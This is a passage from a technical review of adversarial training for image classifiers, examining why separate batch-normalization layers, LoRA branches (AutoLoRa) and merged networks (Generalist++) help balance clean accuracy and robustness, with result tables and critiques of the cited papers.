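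The ImageNet network with α = 0.4 also served as a starting point for fine-tuning on clean images from five datasets. When only the final layer was trainable, average accuracy was 79.27% starting from clean mode and 72.65% from robust mode. Making the token's 768 parameters trainable too closed nearly the whole gap, with averages of 80.61% and 80.17%. Fine-tuning every weight from robust mode gave 88.40%, about one percentage point higher than starting from an ordinarily or adversarially pretrained network. Because this fine-tuning used no adversarial images, the results don't show whether robustness would transfer as easily.

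### Taking dual BN apart

Rebuffi and colleagues separated the affine parameters but did not test separating the statistics alone. Zhang and colleagues tested both, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the hybrid loss, α = 0.5 and ten attack steps. Their version with separate affine parameters normalizes over the actual mixture of clean and adversarial images, which closes the gap left by the accumulated averages in the ResNet-50 experiment.

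| Separate for the two kinds of image | Mode | Clean, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Clean, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one BN) | Single | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Statistics and affine parameters (dual BN) | Robust | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Statistics and affine parameters (dual BN) | Clean | 94.91 | 0.10 | 94.18 | 0.00 |
| Affine parameters only | Robust | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
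| Affine parameters only | Clean | 94.74 | 0.04 | 94.30 | 0.00 |
| Statistics only | Robust | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |
| Statistics only | Clean | 89.22 | 42.95 | 86.35 | 0.00 |

With separate affine parameters and mixed statistics, the network behaves almost exactly like dual BN in both modes and at both budgets. This suggests that estimating statistics over a mixture is not the main problem.

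The one-BN results also cast doubt on the exception that Xie and Yuille made for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' one-BN network reaches 49.75% accuracy under PGD-10, only 1.6 points below dual BN, but just 7.03% under AutoAttack. The earlier reports of robustness on small datasets may have depended on attacks too weak to reveal the problem.

The one-BN network has higher clean accuracy at 16/255 than at 8/255, although stronger adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. Its 93.70% at 16/255 is close to the accuracy of dual BN in clean mode. The network seems to have learned to classify clean images in the ordinary, fragile way, along with some trick that defeats short PGD attacks.

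In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on adversarial images alone but normalized them with statistics from clean images. The clean images passed through the network only to supply these statistics and did not otherwise affect the weights. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 was comparable to that of a network using adversarial statistics.

They then did the same with hybrid training, normalizing each kind of image with the other kind's BNs. The branch that handled adversarial images scored 59.56% on clean images and 22.40% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Without this swap, the scores were 61.84% and 22.51%.

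This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixed statistics cause the damage. In the earlier invented example, clean statistics would leave the adversarial signals a full unit off centre, while mixed statistics leave them only half a unit off. If the larger error is harmless, the smaller one can hardly explain a collapse to 0.48%. Unlike the one-BN network, the crossed network has a second set of affine parameters.

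### Why the plotted statistics looked so different

Zhang and colleagues identified the flaw in Xie and Yuille's plot of running means and variances, which had seemed to show directly that clean and adversarial images form two domains. The different affine parameters in earlier layers could have produced the gap between the clean and adversarial statistics, even if the images did not.

To separate the two causes, they took a trained dual-BN network and computed statistics for all four combinations of image type and affine parameters. For example, they sent clean images through the adversarial branch until its running averages converged, which gave clean statistics under adversarial affine parameters. They called these statistics recalibrated.

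For 20 random channels in an early layer, the statistics of clean and adversarial images were very close when both used the same affine parameters, but far apart when they used different ones. The pattern held through the network. Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one collection of values has to move to match another. When both kinds of image used the adversarial affine parameters, the distance between their statistics was close to zero in every layer, while the two sets of affine parameters differed substantially.

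Another comparison tested adversarial perturbations against random noise of the same size. At 16/255, noise lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack lowered it to zero. Yet both shifted the normalization statistics by similar amounts, so the size of the shift is a poor indicator of how much damage a perturbation does. An attack succeeds because of the direction in which it pushes the signals, which a channel's mean and variance mostly don't capture.

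This result doesn't prove that clean and adversarial images follow the same distribution. They could differ in many ways without changing any channel's mean or variance, and statistical tests can tell them apart. But batch normalization uses only the mean and variance, so the two-domain explanation of dual BN requires these to differ.

The recalibrated statistics also allowed a direct test at inference. Starting from robust mode at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversarial affine parameters and replaced only the statistics:

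- With the original adversarial statistics, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.19%.
- With statistics taken from the clean branch, it fell to 9.16%.
- With clean statistics recalibrated for the adversarial affine parameters, it was 46.55%.

The third result shows that clean images did not cause the loss of robustness in the second, so the second is weaker support for the two-domain hypothesis than it would seem on its own. Swapping in clean statistics destroyed most of the robustness because those statistics described signals that a different set of affine parameters had produced. At 16/255, recalibrated clean statistics did slightly better than the original statistics, with 24.40% against 22.51%.

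With the clean affine parameters, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at or near zero whether the statistics were clean, adversarial or recalibrated. In the MNIST experiment in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, by contrast, statistics from the attacked batch restored much of the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fixed their statistics before the attack, so the difference supports the suspicion that part of the MNIST gain came from changing the function being attacked.

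### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. They argue that hybrid training uses one set of weights for two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness. In their view, the conflict arises because the tasks require different computations, rather than because the images come from different domains.

Clean and adversarial classification can be treated as two tasks, even though the images show the same objects and have the same labels, because the two objectives can favor different classifiers. In the TRADES paper's example of alternating cells, the classifier that is perfect on clean points and the one that does better under attack are different functions over the same inputs. A network with a few parameters reserved for each objective can represent both functions and use one at a time.

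Networks trained on two tasks usually share their lower layers and have separate top layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a ResNet-18 with one shared set of batch normalization layers and two linear output layers, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the adversarial output layer scored 60.72% on clean images and 16.50% under AutoAttack, while the clean output layer scored 91.43% and 1.30%, respectively.

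At inference, both output layers receive identical features for a given image because they share all earlier layers. These features must contain enough robust information for one linear layer to reach 16.50%, while the other layer must rely on information that gives higher accuracy but is more fragile. Splitting the output layer also recovered much of the robustness that the one-BN network had lost, but less than dual BN, which reached 22.51%. Separating parameters throughout the network seems to work better than separating them only at the end.

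The experiment is a less decisive test of the hypothesis itself, because separate output layers are also a common remedy for separate domains, as in Tareen and Yuan's network for five datasets. Two output layers would therefore be expected to succeed under either hypothesis. The recalibrated statistics and the networks that collapsed without using batch statistics are stronger evidence against the two-domain hypothesis.

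The two-task hypothesis is also imprecise. It implies that separate parameters should help, but not how many are needed, where they should go, or why a shared network with group normalization fails less badly than one with instance normalization. Zhang and colleagues count TRADES among the methods the hypothesis explains, and they found that adding a similar KL term can make even a one-BN network robust. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it is compatible with both separate and shared parameters.

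Some newer work still uses the older explanation. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains networks that can run at several widths, so that one set of weights suits both large and small devices. Its starting point already had separate BNs for each width and for clean and adversarial images, which the paper justifies by a mismatch between the clean and adversarial distributions. Adding a separate output layer for each width improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.71 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.71.

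These gains support the idea that a shared output layer can be a bottleneck even when the normalization layers are separate. They don't show whether clean and adversarial images would benefit from separate output layers, because both still share the output layer for a given width. The robust accuracies also come from PGD-7, a weak attack of the kind that failed to reveal the weakness of Zhang and colleagues' one-BN networks.

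If the separation concerns tasks, there is no obvious reason to stop at two. Each perturbation budget calls for a somewhat different balance between accuracy and robustness, and a single network could have parameters for each. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, do this without storing a separate set for every budget. A small auxiliary network takes the budget ε as input and produces a scale and an offset for each channel. With h as the signal inside the main network, the adjusted signal is:

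h′ = (1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε)

This has the same form as the affine step of batch normalization, except that the scale and offset vary continuously with the budget. The additions make a ResNet-18 4.6% larger. During training, the program picks a budget at random, attacks the network at that strength and gives the auxiliary network the same budget.

On CIFAR-10, when given the correct budget each time, the network scored 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under PGD-20 at 8/255. Separate ResNet-18s, each trained for one of these conditions, scored 95.09% and 43.10%. A ResNet-18 trained on varying budgets without the auxiliary network scored 87.59% and 39.21%. The last comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Hou and Liu also trained their own network on clean images more often, but the difference is large.

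As the attack budget rises from 0 to 8/255, the learned scale Γ falls in all 16 of the layers that Hou and Liu report, so the network shrinks its internal signals when set for a stronger attack. They suggest that this damps unstable responses. The changes are small, at most 0.04 in any layer.

A few separate parameters let one network cover the whole range of budgets on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, sharing the remaining weights sometimes still reduced accuracy. WideResNet-28-10 scored 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained only at that budget. The smaller ResNet-18 came much closer on robustness, with 34.01% against 36.76%, but lost more than five points of clean accuracy.

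### What separate statistics can add

The evidence so far shows that separate statistics are not necessary, but they can help. The best example is in Zhang and colleagues' own table. At 8/255, separating only the statistics raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to 42.96%, close to dual BN's 46.19%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the benefit shrinks at 16/255, where the same network reached only 10.64%.

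The clean mode of this network deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It scored 89.22% on clean images and 42.95% under AutoAttack, and was more accurate and far more robust than the one-BN network. Its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than that of dual BN's robust mode, and its robustness was 3.2 points lower. This may be the most attractive result in the table for someone who wants a single model with no switching.

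It also complicates the two-task account. Separate affine parameters split the network into an accurate, fragile mode and a less accurate, robust one, whereas with separate statistics at 8/255, both modes have practically the same robustness and their clean accuracies differ by less than four points. Separate statistics therefore cannot have helped by giving each objective its own classifier. They must have changed training in some other way, and mixed statistics may do some harm after all when the budget is moderate. At 16/255, the two modes diverge, with 86.35% clean accuracy in one and 55.91% in the other, but the clean mode has no robustness left.

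*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) provides a second case in which either half of dual BN is sufficient, but its method separates images by how heavily they are altered. It trains on one lightly altered copy of each image, cropped and perhaps flipped, and on further copies with heavier changes to features such as colour, contrast and rotation. Light and heavy copies use separate BNs, and clean and adversarial images share everything within each set of BNs.

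Addepalli and colleagues tested the effects of separating the statistics and the affine parameters on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. They measured robustness with GAMA, a gradient attack that gave results close to AutoAttack's. Robust accuracy was 57.22% with both separated, 56.91% with only the statistics separated, 57.01% with only the affine parameters separated, and 53.86% with everything shared. Clean accuracy was about 89% in all four cases. They conclude that the network needs to compute a different function for each kind of augmentation, and that either different statistics or different affine parameters can provide one.

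Sharing one set of BNs did much more harm in a smaller network with more heavy copies. A ResNet-18 with three heavy copies of each image reached 51.81% with separate BNs and 43.57% with one set. Both networks had an extra loss term that pulled together the predictions for all the copies of an image. Without it, the network with separate BNs still reached 51.67%, but the one with a single set fell to 4.20%.

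Addepalli and colleagues also found that small differences in statistics can have large effects. Their two sets of BN layers had similar means and variances in most layers. But in the network that separated only the statistics, using the heavy-augmentation statistics at inference lowered clean accuracy from 88.61% to 78.69% and robust accuracy from 56.91% to 45.41%. Closely matching plots are therefore weak evidence that a difference is harmless, and Zhang and colleagues' case would be much weaker without the recalibration test.

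It is still unclear whether separate statistics add anything once the affine parameters are separate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, dual BN beat separate affine parameters alone by 1.56 points under AutoAttack at 8/255 but lost to them by 0.29 at 16/255. In Addepalli and colleagues' ablation, the advantage was 0.21 points. These differences are small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues report two AutoAttack figures, 22.51% and 23.14%, for what appears to be the same dual-BN setup at 16/255, a gap of 0.63 points.

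Waseda and colleagues got gains from a second set of BNs, but that set duplicated the affine parameters as well as the normalization statistics, so the gains can't be attributed to either one alone.

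## The view that the two objectives should be optimized through different parameters

In the networks with separate tokens or affine parameters, both objectives still update nearly all of the weights. AutoLoRa, a method for robust fine-tuning, separates the objectives more strictly by training the pretrained feature extractor on the adversarial objective and an attached LoRA branch on the clean objective. The argument for this split is that if the two losses push the same weights in opposing directions, each undoes part of the other's progress, whatever the reason for the conflict.

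### Opposing gradients

Xu and colleagues began by measuring the disagreement. Their baseline was fine-tuning with a TRADES-style loss and every parameter shared. For each training image, they computed the gradients of the clean term and the KL term with respect to the feature extractor's weights θ₁, and took the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = cos( ∇θ₁ CE(h(x), y), ∇θ₁ KL(h(x̃), h(x)) )

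Here h is the whole classifier, x is a clean image, and x̃ is its perturbed copy. A cosine of 1 means that changing the weights in the same direction lowers both losses fastest, and −1 means that the directions that lower each loss fastest are exactly opposite.

On DTD-57, a dataset of texture photographs, the average over all training images stayed between roughly −0.55 and −0.30 for both the baseline and TWINS, with the baseline lower. (They used the version of TWINS that has a KL term, and added up the matching terms from its two normalization passes.)

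Training can still lower both losses when the cosine between their gradients is negative, but more slowly. For example, if the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, a small step along their sum lowers each loss half as fast as a step for that loss alone would.

The conflict also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was always negative, between about −0.5 and −0.2. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, it ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the two objectives agreed for part of the training.

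Some of the negative similarity between the two objectives' gradients comes from the form of the loss. The cross-entropy term raises the network's confidence on the clean image. The gradient of the KL term also flows through the clean prediction and pulls it towards the prediction on the perturbed image, which is usually less confident.

Xu and colleagues compared the baseline with TWINS to argue that the conflict does harm. On DTD-57, the baseline had lower similarity and lower accuracy under PGD-10 (23.49%, against 24.87% for TWINS). Because the two methods differ in several ways, this comparison cannot establish that the conflict caused the lower accuracy.

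They also linked the conflict to unstable training. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, they tried initial learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03. The baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack varied from 18.29% to 24.07%. TWINS reached 25.45% at 0.01 but 1.00%, which is chance level, at 0.03.

### Three terms and two paths

AutoLoRa sends clean and perturbed images along different paths. The ordinary path h uses the feature extractor θ₁ and then the classifier head θ₂. The second path, written here as h′, adds the low-rank product BA to the feature extractor's weights and treats θ₁ itself as a constant:

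h: θ₁, then θ₂

h′: stop-gradient(θ₁) + BA, then θ₂

This notation treats the feature extractor as one large matrix. A real network has many layers, each of which needs its own B and A. The loss has three terms:

λ₁ · CE(h′(x), y) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(h(x̃), y) + λ₂ · KL(h(x̃), h′(x))

The first term trains the second path to label clean images, and the middle term trains the ordinary path to label perturbed images. The KL term pulls the ordinary path's prediction on the perturbed image towards the second path's prediction on the clean image.

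Xu and colleagues describe the KL term as knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). These probabilities carry more information than a label alone. For a photograph of cracked mud, the teacher might give 70% to "cracked" and 20% to "wrinkled", from which the student can learn that the two textures look alike. In AutoLoRa, the LoRA path is the teacher and the feature extractor is the student, so the clean objective still influences the feature extractor, but only indirectly.

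A training step starts with a batch of 128 images. The program runs ten PGD steps to perturb them, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. It passes the clean images through h′ and the perturbed ones through h, adds up the loss and computes all the gradients. The three terms reach different parameters:

| Term | Feature extractor θ₁ | LoRA branch A, B | Classifier head θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
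| Clean cross-entropy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL | Yes, through the perturbed image | Yes, through the clean image | Yes, through both |

Everything A contributes passes through B, which starts at zero, so A receives no gradient at the first step. Only B changes in the branch at that step, and A starts to change at the next one.

The stop-gradient makes θ₁ a constant only when computing gradients. Each time the adversarial terms change the feature extractor, the clean path changes too, so the branch learns a correction to weights that keep changing.

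The two objectives are less separate than the term "disentangled" implies, because the shared classifier head receives gradients from both. Xu and colleagues measured similarity only in the feature extractor, so their results don't cover any conflict in the head. In Zhang and colleagues' network with two output layers, splitting this one layer recovered much of the lost robustness, so the head may matter more than its size suggests.

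The KL term also changes the teacher. Distillation usually holds the teacher fixed, but neither the published loss nor the algorithm applies a stop-gradient to h′(x) in this term, and the algorithm updates A and B with the gradient of the whole loss. Suppose the teacher assigns the correct label a probability of 90% on the clean image, while the student assigns it 40% on the perturbed one. The KL term raises the student's probability and lowers the teacher's. Another stop-gradient could keep the term from changing the teacher, but it is hard to say whether that would help. A teacher that stays close to its student may be easier to imitate, but its predictions on clean images are also worse.

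Xu and colleagues measured gradient similarity again in AutoLoRa and found it strongly positive, at about 0.50 to 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 to 0.82 on DTD-57. They take this as confirmation that the branch removes the conflict. But they compared a different pair of gradients this time, those of the adversarial cross-entropy and the KL term, because the gradient of the clean cross-entropy no longer reaches the feature extractor. Both terms train the prediction on the same perturbed image, one towards the correct label and the other towards the prediction of a teacher that usually favours that label, so one would expect their gradients to be similar.

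### What the name obscures

Ordinary LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and keeps the branch. AutoLoRa trains every weight in the feature extractor and discards the branch before inference.

AutoLoRa's branch adds 4.87% to the number of parameters at the default rank of 8, and the finished classifier is exactly as large and fast as one from the baseline. But training still requires full gradients for the feature extractor and ten attack steps for every batch, as ordinary adversarial fine-tuning does. AutoLoRa does not offer the memory savings that LoRA brings to language models.

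### Schedules for the loss weights

The "Auto" in the name refers to schedules that replace a manual search for the loss weights and the learning rate. At the start of each epoch, the program measures S, the LoRA path's accuracy on the clean training images, and sets:

λ₁ = 1 − S^α

λ₂ = λ₂max · S^α

By default α is 1 and λ₂max is 6. The weights then shift as follows:

| Weight on | When S = 40% | When S = 80% |
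|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy (λ₁) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy (1 − λ₁) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| KL (λ₂) | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The KL term always has six times the weight of the adversarial cross-entropy. The part of the loss that reaches the feature extractor is therefore:

S · [ CE(h(x̃), y) + 6 · KL(h(x̃), h′(x)) ]

The balance inside the brackets never changes. For these weights, multiplying the loss by S has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by S, apart from weight decay, so the schedule amounts to a warm-up for the feature extractor. In the first epoch, S is at chance level, about 2% on DTD-57, because the classifier head is random. The feature extractor therefore barely changes while the branch and the head learn the new task from clean images.

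The schedule also increases the weight of the KL term relative to the clean cross-entropy as clean accuracy rises. The ratio is 4 at 40% accuracy and 24 at 80%, and it would be 594 at 99%. If the KL gradient reaches A and B, then late in training the branch learns mostly to match its own student's outputs.

The justification for this schedule changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from 2023, Xu and colleagues argued that the branch should learn clean images quickly so that it could supply good soft labels, and that λ₂ should grow as those labels became trustworthy. In the final version, they instead cite graduated optimization, which means solving an easy version of a problem first and gradually making it harder. The formula is the same, except that the adjustable λ₂max replaced the fixed factor of 6.

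Work on ordinarily pretrained networks suggests another reason to put the clean task first. When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned with a fixed budget of 4/255, clean validation accuracy began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The length of the delay correlated above 90% with the eventual loss of clean accuracy. Their remedy, a budget that starts at zero, also lets the network learn the task before it has to learn robustness. AutoLoRa's warm-up may help for the same reason, independently of its separate branch.

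Xu and colleagues varied α, which controls the shape of the schedule, with higher values delaying the adversarial training. They report that robust accuracy increases until α = 1 and then declines, but on CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-10 was highest at α = 0.5, at 33.57% compared with 32.71% at the default. At α = 3, clean accuracy reached 64.80%, 2.7 points above the default, while robust accuracy was 1.6 points lower. At α = 5, robust accuracy dropped to 20.21%.

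The first version called the method "parameter-free", and RobustSSL, a benchmark site for networks with robust self-supervised pretraining, still describes it that way. The final version dropped the phrase from its title. A user can run AutoLoRa without a hyperparameter search, but it still has settings, including the rank, α and λ₂max. The results above show that α can matter a good deal.

### Schedule for the learning rate

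The learning rate starts at 0.01, and the program re-evaluates it at regular checkpoints, for example every four epochs, using a validation set of 5% of the training images attacked with PGD-10. The idea comes from AutoAttack's automatic step sizes.

The program halves the learning rate if robust validation accuracy has improved in too few epochs since the last checkpoint, or if neither the learning rate nor the best robust accuracy has changed since then. After each cut, training resumes from the most robust weights found so far. Training ends after 60 epochs, or once the learning rate drops below 0.00001, which takes ten cuts.

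The published formula for the first condition appears to contain a mistake. It cuts the rate if robust accuracy fell in no more than 75% of epochs, so a network that improved in every epoch would trigger a cut. The accompanying text describes a cut when accuracy fails to rise often enough, which makes more sense.

The learning rate schedule saves the user a search for an initial learning rate but contributes little to AutoLoRa's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, AutoLoRa reached 27.48% under AutoAttack with the schedule. Without it, AutoLoRa reached 27.51%, 27.21% and 27.33% at three initial rates that had given the baseline and TWINS very different results. Adding the schedule to TWINS slightly lowered its accuracy under PGD-10 on all four datasets tested, with the largest drop, 1.31 points, on DTD-57.

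This leaves the branch and the schedule for the loss weights as possible sources of the improvement. Xu and colleagues don't separate the two, which would have required running the branch with fixed weights or giving the baseline a similar warm-up without a branch.

### Results on six datasets

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, then fine-tuned and tested them at 8/255. For the baseline and TWINS, they used the learning rates that Liu and colleagues had chosen by searching separately on each dataset, while AutoLoRa used the same settings for every dataset. Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under AutoAttack.

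| Network | Dataset | Clean (%): baseline | TWINS | AutoLoRa | Robust (%): baseline | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 81.51 | 85.27 | 84.20 | 47.52 | 47.89 | 48.95 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 58.55 | 63.03 | 62.10 | 24.07 | 25.45 | 27.48 |
| ResNet-18 | DTD-57 (textures) | 47.86 | 49.07 | 48.72 | 20.37 | 20.87 | 21.91 |
| ResNet-18 | DOG-120 (dog breeds) | 47.23 | 48.73 | 48.57 | 8.14 | 9.35 | 10.75 |
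| ResNet-18 | CUB-200 (birds) | 47.88 | 51.62 | 51.00 | 15.66 | 15.95 | 16.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Caltech-256 | 61.85 | 65.22 | 64.16 | 38.17 | 38.23 | 39.00 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 86.33 | 86.50 | 86.93 | 51.67 | 51.73 | 52.00 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 63.25 | 65.52 | 66.20 | 28.26 | 28.37 | 29.50 |
| ResNet-50 | DTD-57 (textures) | 52.99 | 54.22 | 53.35 | 23.35 | 23.88 | 25.59 |
| ResNet-50 | DOG-120 (dog breeds) | 62.68 | 63.64 | 62.33 | 12.73 | 14.41 | 17.44 |
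| ResNet-50 | CUB-200 (birds) | 57.27 | 63.58 | 62.78 | 23.09 | 23.71 | 24.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Caltech-256 | 66.78 | 69.41 | 69.85 | 42.17 | 42.27 | 42.63 |

AutoLoRa was more robust than TWINS in all 12 cases, by 0.27 to 3.03 points and by 1.18 on average. Its clean accuracy was lower in nine of the 12, and lower by 0.47 points on average. Some of the gain in robustness could therefore come from a different position on the same tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy.

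The comparison with the baseline is more favourable. AutoLoRa gained an average of 1.76 points of robust accuracy and 2.17 points of clean accuracy. The one exception was ResNet-50 on dog breeds, where clean accuracy fell by 0.35 points. (The paper lists this as a gain of 0.15, which its own figures contradict.)

Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and used t-tests to compare the methods. All 12 robustness gains over TWINS were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Clean accuracy fell in nine comparisons and rose in three, and four of the losses and two of the gains were significant.

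AutoLoRa's largest gain, on dog breeds with a ResNet-50, almost disappears under a weaker attack. It beat TWINS by 3.03 points under AutoAttack but by only 0.34 under PGD-10, where all three methods scored about 25%. AutoLoRa's advantage in this case is that its accuracy dropped less when the attack became stronger.

All of these robust accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues reported each method's results from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. They had a validation set, but used it only to adjust the learning rate. Since they chose the epoch the same way for every method, the differences between methods should be more reliable than the scores themselves. However, a method whose accuracy fluctuates more between epochs benefits more from this selection. Several of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On the texture test set, the ResNet-18's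 gain of 1.04 points over TWINS is about 20 of 1,880 images.

### Transformers, rank and pretraining

The transformer experiments are less extensive and include neither AutoAttack nor TWINS, which depends on batch normalization. On CIFAR-10, AutoLoRa improved on the baseline with all four vision transformers tested, raising accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.45 to 0.80 points and clean accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92 points.

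A larger branch can fit clean images better and should therefore be a better teacher. Xu and colleagues varied the rank of the branch on a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy under PGD-10:

| Rank | Added parameters (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | DTD-57 (%) | CUB-200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 52.71 | 32.00 | 25.43 | 22.06 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 52.75 | 32.75 | 24.95 | 22.51 |
| 8 | 4.87 | 54.27 | 32.71 | 27.34 | 22.70 |
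| 16 | 9.62 | 54.17 | 32.63 | 27.23 | 21.92 |

Raising the rank from 4 to 8 improved results on CIFAR-10 and the texture dataset but made little difference on the other two datasets. Raising it above 8 brought no further improvement on any of them.

The CIFAR-10 results do not fully fit the explanation based on gradients. The branch prevents the clean cross-entropy from updating the feature extractor at any rank, yet with ranks of 2 and 4, AutoLoRa was slightly less robust than the baseline that shares every parameter (52.97%). Removing the clean gradient was evidently not enough to improve robustness at these ranks on this dataset, and the quality of the teacher seems to matter too.

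Pretraining made a bigger difference than any of these choices. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18s pretrained with different perturbation budgets (zero means ordinary pretraining). The table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

| Pretraining budget | CIFAR-100 (%): baseline | TWINS | AutoLoRa | DTD-57 (%): baseline | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.33 | 26.24 | 27.21 | 7.23 | 8.72 | 9.63 |
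| 1/255 | 26.33 | 27.67 | 29.97 | 23.62 | 20.32 | 24.41 |
| 4/255 | 30.08 | 30.37 | 32.71 | 23.49 | 24.87 | 27.34 |
| 8/255 | 31.44 | 31.83 | 33.31 | 25.48 | 25.16 | 27.63 |

AutoLoRa came first in every row, but on the textures it could not make up for ordinary pretraining. Its clean accuracy there was 26.54% with ordinary pretraining and 46.22% with a pretraining budget of only 1/255. Ordinary pretraining did much less harm on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images to the textures' 2,760. There, AutoLoRa had twice the baseline's robust accuracy after ordinary pretraining, although TWINS did nearly as well without a LoRA branch.

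Ngnawé and colleagues cite these runs as evidence that AutoLoRa needs robust pretraining. The claim is fair for the texture results but too strong for CIFAR-100, where AutoLoRa without robust pretraining still reached 83% of the robust accuracy it achieved with its default pretraining. They also object to AutoLoRa's use of a TRADES loss, which they consider harder to scale than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

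With their gradually increasing budget, an ordinarily pretrained ResNet-50 reached 67.56% clean and 23.01% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 at 8/255. AutoLoRa's adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 reached 69.85% and 42.63%. The training recipes differ in other ways, but pretraining probably accounts for most of the nearly 20-point gap in robust accuracy, since clean accuracy differs by only about two points.

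### Branches that stay in the network

Other researchers have used LoRA for robustness in the more usual way, freezing the backbone and keeping the branch after training. *AutoLoRa* does not test this setup, so it cannot show how much it gains from training the whole feature extractor.

*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) compares full and LoRA-only adversarial fine-tuning of a ViT-B transformer on CIFAR-10. Training all 85 million parameters gave 87.22% clean accuracy and 48.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. Freezing the backbone and training only LoRA branches, with 9.4 million parameters, gave 87.87% and 47.25%. Many users would accept this 1.3-point loss of robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy, to train a ninth as many parameters.

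The method in that paper, HyperAT, also uses separate branches, but divides them by defence method instead of by clean and adversarial images. Each branch learns from a different adversarial training loss, and the branches share knowledge during training. The branch for standard adversarial training reached 49.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly better than full fine-tuning, with twice as many trainable parameters as plain LoRA. Merging independently trained branches worked less well, so the benefit apparently depends on sharing knowledge between them.

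*A Low-Rank Defense Method for Adversarial Attack on Diffusion Models* (2026) is closer to AutoLoRa in what it separates. Diffusion models generate images, and people often use LoRA to adapt them to a new subject. Adversarial examples among the training images can spoil this adaptation. The defence adds a second LoRA branch for attacked images alongside the usual one, and a learned balance parameter mixes the two outputs. Both branches stay in the model, and neither is used to train the other. Because the task is image generation, its results do not test AutoLoRa.

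### Two whole networks

Separation can go further than a branch. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train one complete network on clean images and another on adversarial images, then merge their weights. Their paper extends Generalist, a method they first published in 2023. The two networks, called base learners, have the same architecture. A third copy of the weights, the global learner, never trains directly. After every step, it moves slightly towards a weighted average of the other two:

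θ_global ← 0.999 · θ_global + 0.001 · [ γ · θ_adv + (1 − γ) · θ_clean ]

The base learners train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, both learners load the global weights every five epochs and then diverge again. Only the global learner is used at inference, so the final classifier is the size of a single network and has one mode.

In AutoLoRa, clean information reaches the final network through the clean path's predictions, which the feature extractor learns from. Generalist++ instead averages the clean learner's weights into the final network. Its copying step keeps the two learners fairly similar, which is necessary because averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless one.

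The copying interval matters for the same reason. In experiments with three base learners, copying after every epoch lowered clean accuracy because the clean learner had too little time to specialize. Copying every seven epochs also did slightly worse than every five. The three-learner version worked best when the average gave all its weight to one adversarial learner for most of the training and shifted towards the others only near the end. AutoLoRa's schedule has the opposite order, with the clean task first. The two schedules do not directly conflict, because all of the base learners in Generalist++ train from the beginning and only the averaging is delayed.

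Full separation also lets each objective have its own optimizer, whereas a network that trains on the sum of two losses has to use one optimizer for both. In the same three-learner version, the best combination was Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, for the clean learner and ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the adversarial ones. Using Adam for an adversarial learner noticeably reduced robustness.

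Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the global learner's expected loss satisfies:

E[ℓ(θ_global)] ≤ E[ℓ(θ)] + R/T + 2 · √( (2/T) · log(1/δ) )

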